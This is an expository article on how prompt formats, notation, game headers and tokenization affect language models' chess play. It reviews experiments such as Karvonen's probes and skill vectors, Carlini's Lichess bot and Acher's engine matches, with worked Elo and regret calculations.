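# How prompt format changes the chess performance of language models

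## How a chess game is written as text and how play is scored

A large language model is a program that continues or replies to text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its training text includes many chess games, because players record their games in letters and digits and post them online. A model can therefore play chess without a board. A person or a program sends it the game so far, the model writes a move, and the next request includes the opponent's reply.

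The prompt, which is the text the model receives, affects how well it plays. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which game headers, worked examples and the style of the move list substantially changed performance. A language model's published chess rating therefore reflects both the model and the prompt used to test it.

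Dedicated chess programs, called engines, search through huge numbers of possible continuations, and the best are far stronger than any human. Researchers who test language models mostly use the free engine Stockfish, both to play against the model and to evaluate its moves.

### One position in five forms

Chess players name a square by its column (file), a to h from White's left, and its row (rank), 1 to 8 from White's side. Suppose White moves a pawn to e4, Black answers with a pawn to e5, and White brings a knight out to f3. Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard file format for games, holds this as follows:

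```
[Event "Casual Game"]
[Site "?"]
[Date "????.??.??"]
[Round "?"]
[White "?"]
[Black "?"]
[Result "*"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 *
```

The bracketed lines are the header. *PGN Reference* (Edwards, 1994) requires these seven tags for archived games, in this order, with question marks for unknown values and an asterisk as the result of a game still in progress. Other tags are optional, including WhiteElo and BlackElo for the players' ratings. Some experimenters fill in the names and ratings of grandmasters to see whether the model then plays better. Because the header includes the result, a model reading a finished game from the top processes the outcome before the moves. The standard also prohibits illegal moves in the move list, so a collection of PGN files should contain only legal play, apart from errors.

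The moves are in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which gives a capital letter for the piece (none for a pawn) and the square it goes to. An x marks a capture and a plus sign marks a check. For example, exd8=Q means that a pawn on the e-file captures on d8 and becomes a queen. SAN is short, about three characters a move, because it normally leaves out the starting square. But if White has knights on c3 and g1 that can both go to e2, the writer must show which one moves by writing Nce2 or Nge2. If a black bishop pins the c3 knight to the white king, only the g1 knight can legally go to e2, and the correct form is Ne2. Writing correct SAN reliably therefore requires knowing where the pieces are and which of them can legally move.

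Engines use a different notation, which comes from the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), the protocol through which they exchange commands with other programs. A UCI move is a start square followed by an end square:

```
e2e4 e7e5 g1f3
```

In UCI, castling is written as the king's move (e1g1) and a promotion adds a letter (e7e8q), as shown in the protocol's own text, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions, uses UCI rather than SAN because the string alone identifies the move, which makes automatic marking simple. UCI omits the piece's name and any capture sign, so nothing in g1f3 shows that a knight moved, and e4d5 looks the same whether or not it is a capture.

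SAN and UCI move lists both record only the moves played, so to find out what stands on a given square, a reader has to set up the initial position and apply every move in turn. This is easy after three plies (half-moves) but laborious after eighty, when one early mistake about a capture can make every later position wrong.

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) records the position instead:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
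```

The first field describes the board from the eighth rank down to the first, with a slash between ranks. Capital letters are White's pieces, and lowercase letters are Black's. A digit gives the number of consecutive empty squares, so pppp1ppp is a row of black pawns with a gap on the e-file. The next two fields are b, because Black is to move, and KQkq, because both players may still castle on either side. The hyphen means no pawn has just advanced two squares, which could allow an en passant capture. The 1 is the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the 2 is the move number.

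A FEN string does not record the moves that led to a position. If play continues from this position with 2... Nf6 3. Ng1 Ng8 4. Nf3, the board returns to the same arrangement, and the FEN differs only in its last two numbers, which are now 5 and 4. Repeating these moves produces the position a third time, which allows a player to claim a draw. A model that receives only the FEN cannot determine that a draw is available, because the counters, now 9 and 6, are consistent with many other games.

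A text diagram spends one character on every square:

```
r n b q k b n r
p p p p . p p p
. . . . . . . .
. . . . p . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K B . R
```

With a grid, the reader doesn't have to count empty squares. The bare grid omits whose turn it is, the castling rights and the counters, so experimenters who want the model to have this information must add it on a separate line. Like FEN, the grid doesn't show the earlier moves.

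The fifth form is a description in words:

> Black is to move. White has a king on e1, queen d1, rooks a1 and h1, bishops c1 and f1, knights b1 and f3, and pawns on a2, b2, c2, d2, e4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on e8, queen d8, rooks a8 and h8, bishops c8 and f8, knights b8 and g8, and pawns on a7, b7, c7, d7, e5, f7, g7 and h7. Both sides may castle on either wing. No en passant capture is possible. One half-move has passed since the last pawn move or capture, and this is move 2.

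In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) generated descriptions of this type from FEN strings with a template, to test whether models evaluate a position the same way in both forms. Each description contains all the information in the FEN, so missing information cannot explain a difference between the two answers. By contrast, an ordinary prose sentence saying that White gave up material on move 23 and won with a passed pawn conveys the plan but doesn't give enough detail to set up the board.

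### How the game reaches a model

A completion model continues whatever text it gets. The experimenter sends it the game up to the point where a move is due, such as the PGN text above without its final asterisk, and takes the next move from the continuation. The prompt needs no instruction or question. The harness, the program that builds the prompt and reads the reply, has to cut the output after one move because the model would otherwise continue with the opponent's moves.

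A chat model has had further training to answer messages. Its input consists of a system message with standing instructions, user messages from the person, and assistant messages with the model's own replies. One way to present a game is to put the whole move list, or a FEN, into a single user message and send a fresh one each turn. Another is to put only the opponent's latest move, such as Nf3, in each user message, with the model's own moves in the assistant messages. Either way, role markers and usually an instruction surround the moves, so the input no longer looks like a PGN file even if every move in it is the same.

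Lesort's team used a self-contained version of the single-message layout. Their system message describes the input and the reply format and includes a one-sentence instruction to give the best move. The user message gives the FEN, the side to move and a list of all legal moves. Every move is an independent call, even within a game, so the model gets no record of how the position arose. The instruction to give a move is only 55 characters long, while the full request came to more than 400 tokens for each model tested, so most of the input is formatting instructions and board data.

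A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. In many current models this is a setting, and the default varies by provider. Hu and colleagues left GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at their defaults, so the GPT and Claude models answered directly and the Gemini model reasoned first. In a preliminary test, the reasoning variant of another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, used 33,107 tokens of working for an answer of 123 tokens, so they switched to the variant without reasoning to save time and money. A reasoning model receives the game in the same messages as any chat model, but it can use its working to replay a move list or lay out a board before it answers, so an awkward notation should, at least in principle, hurt its play less.

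### Scoring the moves

The crudest measure is the illegal-move rate, the share of requested moves that break the rules of chess. Studies differ in what they count as illegal. Lesort and colleagues include replies that their program could not parse, so a good move in a broken format counts against the model. They suspect that bad formatting explains some of the illegal replies that remain even when the prompt lists the legal moves. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per move or per game. If a model makes one illegal move per hundred requests and the errors are independent, about a third of games in which it makes 40 moves will contain at least one. A harness that forfeits those games lowers the model's rating.

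Legal moves can still be terrible, and for that there is regret. Engines score a position in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 traditionally meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the developers have since tied the scale to results, so that +100 now corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine. Regret is the gap between the engine's best move and the model's move, with both scores taken from the side of the player who is moving:

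regret = score after the best move − score after the move played

If the best move leaves the player at +30 and the move played leaves them at −120, the regret is 150 centipawns. Lesort's group had Stockfish search to a nominal depth of 20 half-moves for each score.

A few very bad moves can dominate mean regret. In the puzzle tests, missing a checkmate can add 200,000 centipawns of regret, on a scale where a queen is worth about 900. In the short games against Stockfish, Qwen3.8 27B with the unimproved prompt had a mean regret of 7,094 centipawns per move and a median of 71. Regret also covers only the moves that the harness accepts. If a prompt leads the model to give illegal replies in difficult positions and the game stops there, its regret can look better than it should.

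Testing every prompt on the same fixed positions removes part of this problem. Researchers often use puzzles, which are positions with one clearly best move, and report the share that the model solves. The scoring rules differ here as well. Wen's group checks only the first move of a solution, whereas Lesort's test requires the model to find every move, each from its own position. A model with a 60% chance of finding each move would solve 60% of five-move puzzles if only the first move counted, and about 8% if all five had to be correct and its successes were independent.

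### Games, opponents and Elo ratings

Losing every game to full-strength Stockfish does not show how weak a player is. Experimenters therefore weaken the engine, for example by lowering its Skill Level, which normally ranges from 0 to 20. According to a forum post on Lichess, a free chess site that uses this setting, the engine finds four candidate moves, adds a random error to each move's score, and plays the move that then has the highest score. The size of the error depends on the level. The post puts the site's eight computer levels at roughly under 400 to over 2800 Elo.

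The other control is a target rating. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* gives its range as 1320 to 3190, calibrated in games with two minutes per side plus one second a move and anchored to CCRL 40/4, a rating list for engines. According to the developers' note on the original version, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), the engine converts the target into a Skill Level, and the link to the outside list was "a bit weak". A setting of 1500 is therefore reasonable for comparing two prompts, but much less reliable as evidence that a model plays like a human rated 1500.

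The Elo system itself connects ratings with results. Count a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and, solved for the difference,

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

If a model scores 50% against an opponent, E/(1 − E) is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the two have equal ratings. If a new prompt lifts the score to 75% against the same opponent, the ratio becomes 3, and 400 × log₁₀ 3 is about 191, so the prompt raises the model's rating by about 191 points. Another 191 points would raise the score to 90%. The rating changes faster with the score near 0% and 100%. A score of 99% corresponds to a lead of about 800 points, and a model that loses every game has no finite rating from that match.

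A rating from a short match is also imprecise. If the 75% comes from 100 games without draws, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 83%, or an Elo lead of about 120 to 280 points. The formula also gives only the difference between two ratings. According to the Stockfish FAQ, calculating one player's rating requires knowing the other's, and ratings from pools with different anchors are not comparable.

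### What an experimenter can vary

Lesort and colleagues sort the contents of their optimised prompts into formatting instructions, chess advice, examples and personas. With the board data and the layout included, the list of things that can differ between two chess prompts is longer:

- the record of the game, as SAN, UCI moves, FEN, a diagram, words or some combination
- the header, with famous names, unknown names or none
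- the instruction, with any advice (look at checks and captures first) or role (you are a grandmaster)
- a list of the legal moves
- worked examples with their answers
- what the model must write before its move, such as an explanation or the whole game again
- the notation and packaging of the reply
- the division into messages
- move numbers, spaces and line breaks

Retries after an illegal reply, the amount of reasoning and the randomness of the model's output also affect scores, though they are settings of the harness or the model rather than part of the prompt format.

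It is hard to change only one part of a prompt. Replacing a move list with a FEN removes the history, adds the location of every piece and changes the prompt's length. Asking for UCI moves instead of SAN also changes the reply. Lesort's optimisers rewrite only the instruction and the examples, not the board data, so any gain they find is evidence about those two parts and not about notation.

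## Why notation and wording could change a model's moves

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token in a text. When the text is a chess game, the model is rewarded for predicting the move the player actually made, even if it was a blunder, and not for winning. A completion model given half a game therefore estimates how such a document would continue, and anything in the document can affect the estimate, including the players' names, the quality of their play so far and the layout of the file.

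### Imitation as a mixture of players

Suppose players come in a few skill levels, s. A good predictor's probability for a move m should then behave roughly like

P(m | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(m | s, position)

The first factor is the probability that a player of level s produced this text, and the second is how often players of that level choose m in this position. A network need not calculate the sum this way, but its output should be close to the result.

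In an invented position, White can take a pawn but lose a piece three moves later, or win with a quiet rook move.

| Move | Weak players | Strong players |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn grab | 60% | 15% |
| Rook move | 10% | 70% |
| Anything else | 30% | 15% |

Suppose that in some position weak players make a losing pawn grab 60% of the time and a winning rook move 10% of the time, while strong players make them 15% and 70% of the time. If a bare move list suggests a 70% chance that the player is weak, the model gives the pawn grab a probability of 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5% and the rook move 28%, so a harness that takes the most probable move plays the blunder. If adding a header with two grandmasters' names lowers the chance of a weak player to 20%, the pawn grab drops to 24%, the rook move rises to 58%, and the same model plays the winning move. The chosen move changes when the chance of a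 strong player passes about 48%, so a header that raised that chance from 50% to 90% would have no effect on it.

The moves are also evidence about skill. If the header makes a strong player four times as likely as a weak one, and the player then makes three moves that are each four times as common among weak players, the odds go from 4:1 in favour of a strong player to 16:1 against. On this account, a header should matter most early in a game. A model's own mistakes also become part of the game record and make further mistakes more likely.

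The same reasoning supports the claim that a language model plays worse against a weak opponent. Chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so when one player gives away pieces, that is evidence that both are beginners. Stockfish on its lowest setting makes such errors, so a match against it could understate what the model can do. But game records also include some wins by strong players over weak ones, and a model trained on enough of those games should not play worse against a weak opponent.

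A model that learns by imitating players can become stronger than the average player it imitates. If many players go wrong in different ways, the most common move can still be the right one. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) cites work in which models trained on human games outplayed those humans when the models kept to their most probable moves.

### What the training data contained

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. For their experiments, the researchers wrote chess puzzles in the same format, listing the moves that led to each position. Their sample prompts have no header. One begins "1. d4 1... Nf6 2. Nf3 2... d5", repeating the move number before each Black move, and ends at "22...", where the model should give its answer.

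A model trained this way has had a lot of practice predicting the next move from a numbered SAN list. A FEN, an English description or a chat message requires the same skill in a less familiar format, so PGN-like text should produce the best play, at least in a model without chat training. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, used OpenAI's statement to explain why only OpenAI's models had shown any skill at chess by November 2024. His guess is plausible, but the statement concerns GPT-4, and the model that stood out then was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model.

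The 1800 cut-off should also limit how much a rating tag can help. If the weak players in the invented example were instead rated 1800, they might grab the pawn 30% of the time and find the rook move 50% of the time. The rook move would then be more likely than the pawn grab at every possible weighting, so the model would not need the header to avoid the blunder. If the pretraining games had no headers, as the sample prompts suggest, the model would also have to learn what a tag such as WhiteElo means from other chess text.

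Badanin's model, CHSM8, is a fairly clean test of how leaving weak players out of the training games affects a model. It is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with 210 million parameters, and it chooses moves to fit a written description of a playing style. The games that taught it to follow descriptions all came from players rated 2200 or more. Without a prompt it played at 1794 Elo against Stockfish. Requests to "play like an 800 rated player" or "play badly on purpose" left it within the margin of error of that figure. Only prompts that named concrete bad habits weakened it. It fell to 1605 when told to move instantly and ignore every threat, and to 1637 when told to bring the queen out early and push random pawns. The model did use the text of its prompts, since 97% of its castling was queenside when a prompt asked for that. Badanin's explanation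 is that the model never saw a description paired with weak play in training. GPT-4 also learned from a vast amount of other writing, some of it presumably about bad chess, so the filter on its training games may limit it less.

Other chess models have had ratings in their training text, with mixed results. The prompts for *UniMaia* (2026) include sentences that begin "You are an anonymous white player rated" and then give a number, and Badanin lists playing strength among the things these prompts control. *ChessGPT* (2023) fine-tuned language models on a chess corpus and then varied the WhiteElo and BlackElo tags in a PGN header, but the ratings made no noticeable difference to the results.

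Numbers may be an awkward way to convey skill to a language model. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model that doesn't use a separate token for each rating, because few games exist at any exact rating and separate tokens don't record that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Instead, Allie learns one vector for a 500-rated player and one for a 3000-rated player, and blends them in proportion to the rating. A 1500-rated player is represented by 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one. A general model gets only the digits, so a famous name that often appears beside good games might be a stronger cue.

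### Karvonen's probes and skill vectors

Researchers can check whether a network estimates the players' skill by examining its internals. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small GPT-style models on 16 million Lichess games. One had 25 million parameters in 8 layers, and the other had 50 million in 16. The models read PGN move text one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters, and learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules or a board. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Every game in a sample of 100 had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't just reproducing memorized games.

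Karvonen then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict what was on each square from the network's internal activations. There were 13 possibilities per square: empty, or one of six piece types in either colour. The best probes were right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. (If errors were independent, about 23% of positions would still have at least one square wrong.) To test whether the network used this internal representation of the board, Karvonen subtracted the vector for a piece the model was about to move, without changing the text. After the edit, 92% of the larger model's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with about 41% before.

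Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. Karvonen explains in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) that every training game began with a semicolon and "1.", with no header. The training games therefore included no ratings, and the model could estimate skill only from the moves.

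Karvonen used a skill vector to connect that estimate to play. The vector is the difference between the network's average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Karvonen added it to the network or subtracted it while the model played Stockfish at level 0, roughly 1300 Elo. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half after 20 random moves. Each cell below gives the score over 5,000 games.

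| Model and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50M, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25M, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50M, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25M, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Random opening moves cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen proposed that the model played worse because a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between bad players and the model continued it accordingly, rather than because it had learned surface patterns and could not handle unfamiliar positions. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the vector raised the score to 43.2%, a gain of about 230 Elo by the usual formula, without changing the text or what the model had learned.

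This is the best available evidence for the imitation argument, but the argument explains only about half of the drop. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen leaves open whether the rest occurs because the model really struggles with strange positions or because the method is crude. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a weak opponent, because both players' records included random moves.

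In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the larger model's rating by about 23 Elo, while subtracting it lowered the rating by about 490. Karvonen's explanation for the small gain is that the training games averaged 1690 Elo, already above the model's own level, so the model had little unused ability. Cues of strength in a prompt may be limited in the same way, able to remove a handicap that the text has imposed but not to add skill that the network lacks.

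A study of a different chess network suggests that a handicapped model still has the knowledge it fails to use. Maia-2 predicts human moves from a board position and the two players' rating bands. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at low ratings and found the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, accuracy in the lowest band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training that layer on top-rated states alone still gave 80.0%, so the low-rating state already contained the information needed for the better move. Both players always had the same rating, so this experiment doesn't show how a weak opponent affects the model's moves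 either.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a general language model. The small models show that next-token prediction is enough to produce board tracking and an estimate of skill, and that changing the estimate changes the moves. But they can't process English, so they can't be used to test instructions or personas, and editing activations is a stronger intervention than any prompt. They are also brittle. In tests for *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), Karvonen's model rated about 2000 as White and lost every game as Black. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a search for legal move sequences that lead chess models to make illegal replies, and it found the models much less sound than their ordinary play would suggest. Jiao and colleagues state that their result does not establish the same mechanism in language models.

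Chat training, which Karvonen's two networks did not have, may push a model toward good moves whoever the players seem to be, because it rewards helpful answers. But chess is probably a tiny part of that training, so the model may still partly imitate those players.

### A check sign and a trailing space

Models can depend on small marks, such as SAN's plus sign for check, which a reader who has tracked the board doesn't need. Yusuf's *Checking out models* describes a test of Karvonen's 8-layer model in positions where the king was in check. The model's moves were legal 99.3% of the time with the plus signs in the text and 57.6% of the time without them. Removing the x from captures lowered the rate less, from 99.1% to 89.6%. The model had evidently used the plus sign as a shortcut, since every check in its training data was marked with one. After fine-tuning on 10,000 games without plus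 signs, it made legal moves 92.2% of the time when they were missing. A model trained mostly on SAN would lose both the plus sign and the x if an experimenter switched to UCI.

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight reported that openly available models played much worse when the prompt was "1. e4 e5 2. " with a space at the end than when it stopped at the full stop. Cook (2025), in *Practical consequences of tokenization details*, attributes this to the way tokenizers split text. They usually attach a space to the word that follows it. For example, "hello world" is split into "hello" and " world", and " world" has a different token number from "world" at the start of a line.

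In training, the text after "2." normally continued with a token such as " N", which combines the space and the letter. A prompt that stops at the full stop lets the model produce this token. A prompt that ends in a space looks the same to a human reader, but the space is already a separate token, so the model must produce a bare "N" after it, a sequence that was rare in training. The harness can delete the trailing space, or it can remove the last token and allow only continuations that begin with the same characters, a method called token healing. Karvonen's models don't have this problem because every character, including the space, is its own token.

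Tokens also affect how a model chooses a move. Karvonen found that GPT-3.5's tokenizer splits PGN text into pieces of little more than one character, so the model writes a move in several steps. If three knight moves have a probability of 15% each and one bishop move has 30%, the bishop move is the most likely single move. But a program that picks the most likely token at each step would start with N, which has a combined probability of 45%, and then choose a knight move. In UCI, the first character is the file of the starting square, which groups the same moves differently and can lead to a different choice.

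### Tracking a board or decoding one

To find out what stands on e5 late in a game, a reader of a SAN list can look back for the last move to that square, but it is harder to tell whether the piece has since left. The move Nd7 may have emptied e5, f6 or b8. Castling moves a rook that the notation doesn't mention, and an en passant capture removes a pawn from a square that the notation doesn't name. Working out one move can depend on having worked out earlier ones. UCI notation makes this easier because f6d7 includes the square that was emptied, though the reader must still remember which piece stood there.

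Reading a FEN requires only counting along each rank, and the count restarts at each slash and never exceeds eight, however long the game has lasted. But vertical and diagonal lines are still hard to trace. Checking whether a rook on d1 attacks d8 means finding the fourth square in each of eight ranks, and its place in the string varies because digits stand for runs of empty squares. The way tokenizers split these strings adds another difficulty. A FEN also omits the earlier moves, and with them most of the evidence about who is playing. Losing that evidence could help if the game has been full of blunders.

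A model may play better from a familiar move list than from a board string that gives the position directly. With enough training on move lists, a model can track the board internally, as Karvonen's probes show. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) found that access to the board state during training improved performance when the dataset was small. A board string might add little for a model trained on millions of games.

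A prompt can also affect play by letting the model reason in writing before it chooses a move. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and if it must answer at once, it has to fit the whole calculation into them. Karvonen's 8-layer model represented the board most accurately at layer 6, and the 16-layer model needed 12 layers to match it, although Karvonen suspects that both work on candidate moves while computing the board. A model that can write first can set out the position piece by piece and then use that text as input, so a longer answer allows more step-by-step calculation. However, one wrong piece in the written board can cause errors in all the reasoning that follows.

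A reader commenting on Dynomight's post argued for board strings by comparing models to human players. The reader said that asking for an instant move after a bare list of moves is like reading the moves aloud to a player who has no paper and a couple of seconds to reply, which measures something other than chess skill. The reader also recalled that models did much better when given the current position, but gave no figures. *ChessArena* (2025) is a platform on which language models play each other. One of its modes supplies the position as a FEN and allows no reasoning before the move, while others allow it, so researchers can vary the reasoning and keep the notation the same.

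### Predictions for the experiments

The arguments above lead to fairly specific expectations, some of which pull against each other:

- Strong names or ratings in a header should help completion models more than chat models, and more in the first moves than late in a game. The effect should be small if the training games came only from strong players.
- For a model trained on many PGN games, a plain move list should produce better moves than the same game inside a chat message.
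- Bad moves in the record should lower the quality of later moves even when the current position is equal. Replacing the history with a FEN should remove this penalty, so a model that plays just as badly from the FEN has some other problem.
- Against a weaker engine, a completion model should make worse moves in comparable positions. If its regret stays the same, the claim about weak opponents is wrong.
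- Switching from SAN to UCI, or deleting check and capture signs, should raise the illegal-move rate in models trained on SAN.
- A board string should help most in long games and when the model must answer immediately. Reasoning models should gain less from it, and writing out the game before moving should close part of the gap for the others.

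## Game headers naming strong players: engine matches with completion models

On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model OpenAI had just released, played chess at about 1800 Elo. Slatton's earlier GPT-4 chess bot, which used long instructions, board descriptions and room to reason in writing, had lost badly to an engine that looks only one half-move ahead. For the new model, Slatton borrowed another user's prompt style, a PGN file that imitated a grandmaster game and stopped where the next move was due. A user replying to Slatton had advised leaving out long instructions, board descriptions and written reasoning to "stay close to a pure list of moves".

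Slatton based the estimate of 1800 on only a few games, entering the engine's moves by hand. The model beat Stockfish level 4 on Lichess, which Slatton rated at 1700, and lost to level 5, which Slatton rated at 2000. An estimate of 1800 is reasonable given those results, and Boris Power of OpenAI had already given the same number without publishing any data. Another user replied with results from 150 automated games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. That user also estimated about 1800 and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

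The model could clearly play, but it's unclear from the thread how much the header contributed. Between the failure and the success, Slatton had added the names of strong players, but had also changed the model and removed the board description and the written reasoning. Slatton's explanation was that chat training had made the other models worse at chess.

### Carlini's header

Four days later, *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) described a Lichess bot built on the same model. Its header named Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, as White and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800, as Black, and gave the result as a draw. Carlini wrote that the names and ratings mattered "not that much", but this was an impression from playing with the bot, since the blog post included no ablation.

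A header naming strong players doesn't guarantee strong moves. In one of Carlini's examples, the header named two of the best players in history, and the game began 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, a joke opening called the Bongcloud in which White moves the king on move two. The model answered 2... Ke7, which is just as bad. But people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking, and their opponents often copy it, as happened in a well-known game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. A model that imitates game records should copy it too, and Carlsen's name in the header may have made that reply more likely.

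Carlini measured the effect of the moves themselves with several thousand Lichess puzzles, giving the model each position as the list of moves from the original game. For each position, a program then found a second move list that was legal but absurd and led to exactly the same board. The model did only about half as well on the puzzles with the absurd lists. Carlini suggested that either the model was imitating weak players or the strange moves had corrupted its internal picture of the board. Karvonen later tried to separate these two explanations with a skill vector. Carlini reported that the header, by comparison, had only a small effect.

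Carlini's bot also had a formatting problem with castling. An opponent castled kingside, which SAN writes as O-O, and the model continued the text with "-O", changing the opponent's move to queenside castling, O-O-O. Carlini fixed this by adding a space after O-O. A trailing space does harm elsewhere, so the harness has to add one only after this move.

### Acher's 878 games

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, set out to replace such anecdotes with a larger sample. Acher, a professor of computer science, listed what could vary between experiments (model, temperature, output limit, header, colour, opponent and opening) and counted 2,880 combinations. Ten games for each would have meant 28,800 games. With a budget of $100, Acher played 878, divided as follows:

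| Model | Type | Games |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 573 |
| gpt-4 | chat | 179 |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 73 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 53 |

The main opponent was Stockfish 16, set to several skill levels that Acher estimated at about 1300 to 2000 Elo. An illegal reply ended the game. Acher calculated ratings with the International Chess Federation (FIDE) method, which adjusts the opponents' average rating up or down by an amount that depends on the percentage score.

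The completion models received only a PGN header and the moves so far. Most games used a header for an imaginary world championship match, and 99 used an altered version.

| Tag | Original header | Altered header |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 2024 world championship match | an unnamed tournament |
| White | Carlsen, Magnus (2885) | MVL, Magnus (2737) |
| Black | Nepomniachtchi, Ian (2812) | Ivanchuk, Ian (2612) |
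| Result | 1-0 | 1-0 |
| Titles, player IDs, time control | included | left out |

Against Stockfish, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 439 games and made an illegal reply in 70 of them, or 16%. Those replies were 0.3% of the moves it played, but the games were long, with a median of 44 moves. Its rating was 1743 over the games without an illegal reply and 1696 when Acher counted the other 70 as losses. These figures combine games at two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Acher considered temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the fairer setting and settled on an estimate of 1750, give or take 50, with the margin judged rather than calculated.

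The post gives totals for each header and each temperature separately. Since Acher used the altered header only at temperature 0, subtraction gives the number of games and illegal replies for each combination:

| Header and temperature | Games | Games with an illegal reply | Elo, all games | Elo, legal games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 | 239 | 22 (9%) | 1742 | 1789 |
| Altered, 0 | 99 | 19 (19%) | 1752 | 1808 |
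| Original, 0.8 | 101 | 29 (29%) | 1519 | 1573 |

Acher concluded that the altered header had no significant effect on either rating or legality. The ratings do agree closely, although 99 games can't exclude a moderate difference. Badanin gives the 95% margin for an Elo estimate as about 70 points after 100 games and 50 after 200, so the 10-point gap between the headers has a margin of around 85 points. (Acher gives 1742 both for all games at temperature 0 and for the original header alone. If the comparison group includes the altered games, removing them would change its rating by only a few points.)

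The conclusion about legality is less secure. Acher compared 19 illegal games under the altered header with 51 under the original one, but 29 of those 51 were played at the higher temperature. At temperature 0, the altered header has about twice the rate of illegal games, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The header may still not be the cause. In 16 of the 19 games, the model wrote "1-0" instead of a move, which it did almost only as Black, and the post doesn't show how often it played Black under each header.

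Temperature had a much larger effect than the header. At a temperature of 0.8, the rating fell by more than 200 points, and the share of games with an illegal reply was more than twice the overall share at 0. Acher called the difference in illegal replies slight, but that description compared the number of affected games, 41 at 0 and 29 at 0.8, and the group of games at 0.8 was much smaller.

### "1-0" and the missing queen

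In 49 of the 70 games with an illegal reply, the model wrote "1-0", the PGN notation for a win by White, and in four more it wrote "1-". In five it began a PGN comment, and in six it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece. The model gave an ordinary move that was illegal on the board in only the other six games, 1.4% of the 439. Acher's examples include moving a pinned piece and jumping over another piece.

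A PGN file repeats its result at the end of the move list. Both of Acher's headers contained the tag for a White win, so "1-0" was a natural continuation once White was clearly winning. Acher had Stockfish evaluate 48 of the positions where the model wrote "1-0". White had a forced mate in 19 of them and a decisive advantage in 25, and the other four were unclear. Acher also considered the more flattering interpretation that the model was resigning.

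Consistent with the tag, the model wrote "1-0" 49 times and never wrote "0-1", although it played White more often than Black and lost more games than it won. But the harness could also explain this. When the model had White, the prompt ended with a move number such as "31.", which is followed in a PGN file by a move, not a result. When it had Black, the prompt ended with White's move, which can be followed directly by a result. Changing only the tag, to an asterisk, would show which of the two mattered, but Acher did not try this.

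A model can also stop in lost positions because people do. *chessLLM*, the documentation of a small character-level chess model, describes this behaviour in a model that was not told to resign. The model ended games in positions with a median score of −616 centipawns, compared with −18 at randomly chosen earlier points in the same games. An asterisk in the Result tag might therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

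The "1-0" replies distort the comparison between colours. The model was rated 1725 as White and 1809 as Black when only legal games are counted, but 1715 as White and 1671 as Black when all games are counted. It played Black in 59 of the 70 illegal games, and most of these were already lost when it wrote "1-0". Leaving them out removes mainly defeats, which makes the model look stronger as Black than it was. The overall rating of 1743 for legal games is probably too high for the same reason.

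The unfinished promotions have a different cause. Acher limited each reply to five or six tokens to stop the model from writing past its move. If each token holds about one character, as Karvonen found for this kind of text, a limit of five cuts "gxh8=Q" to "gxh8=". The harness then rejects the incomplete move.

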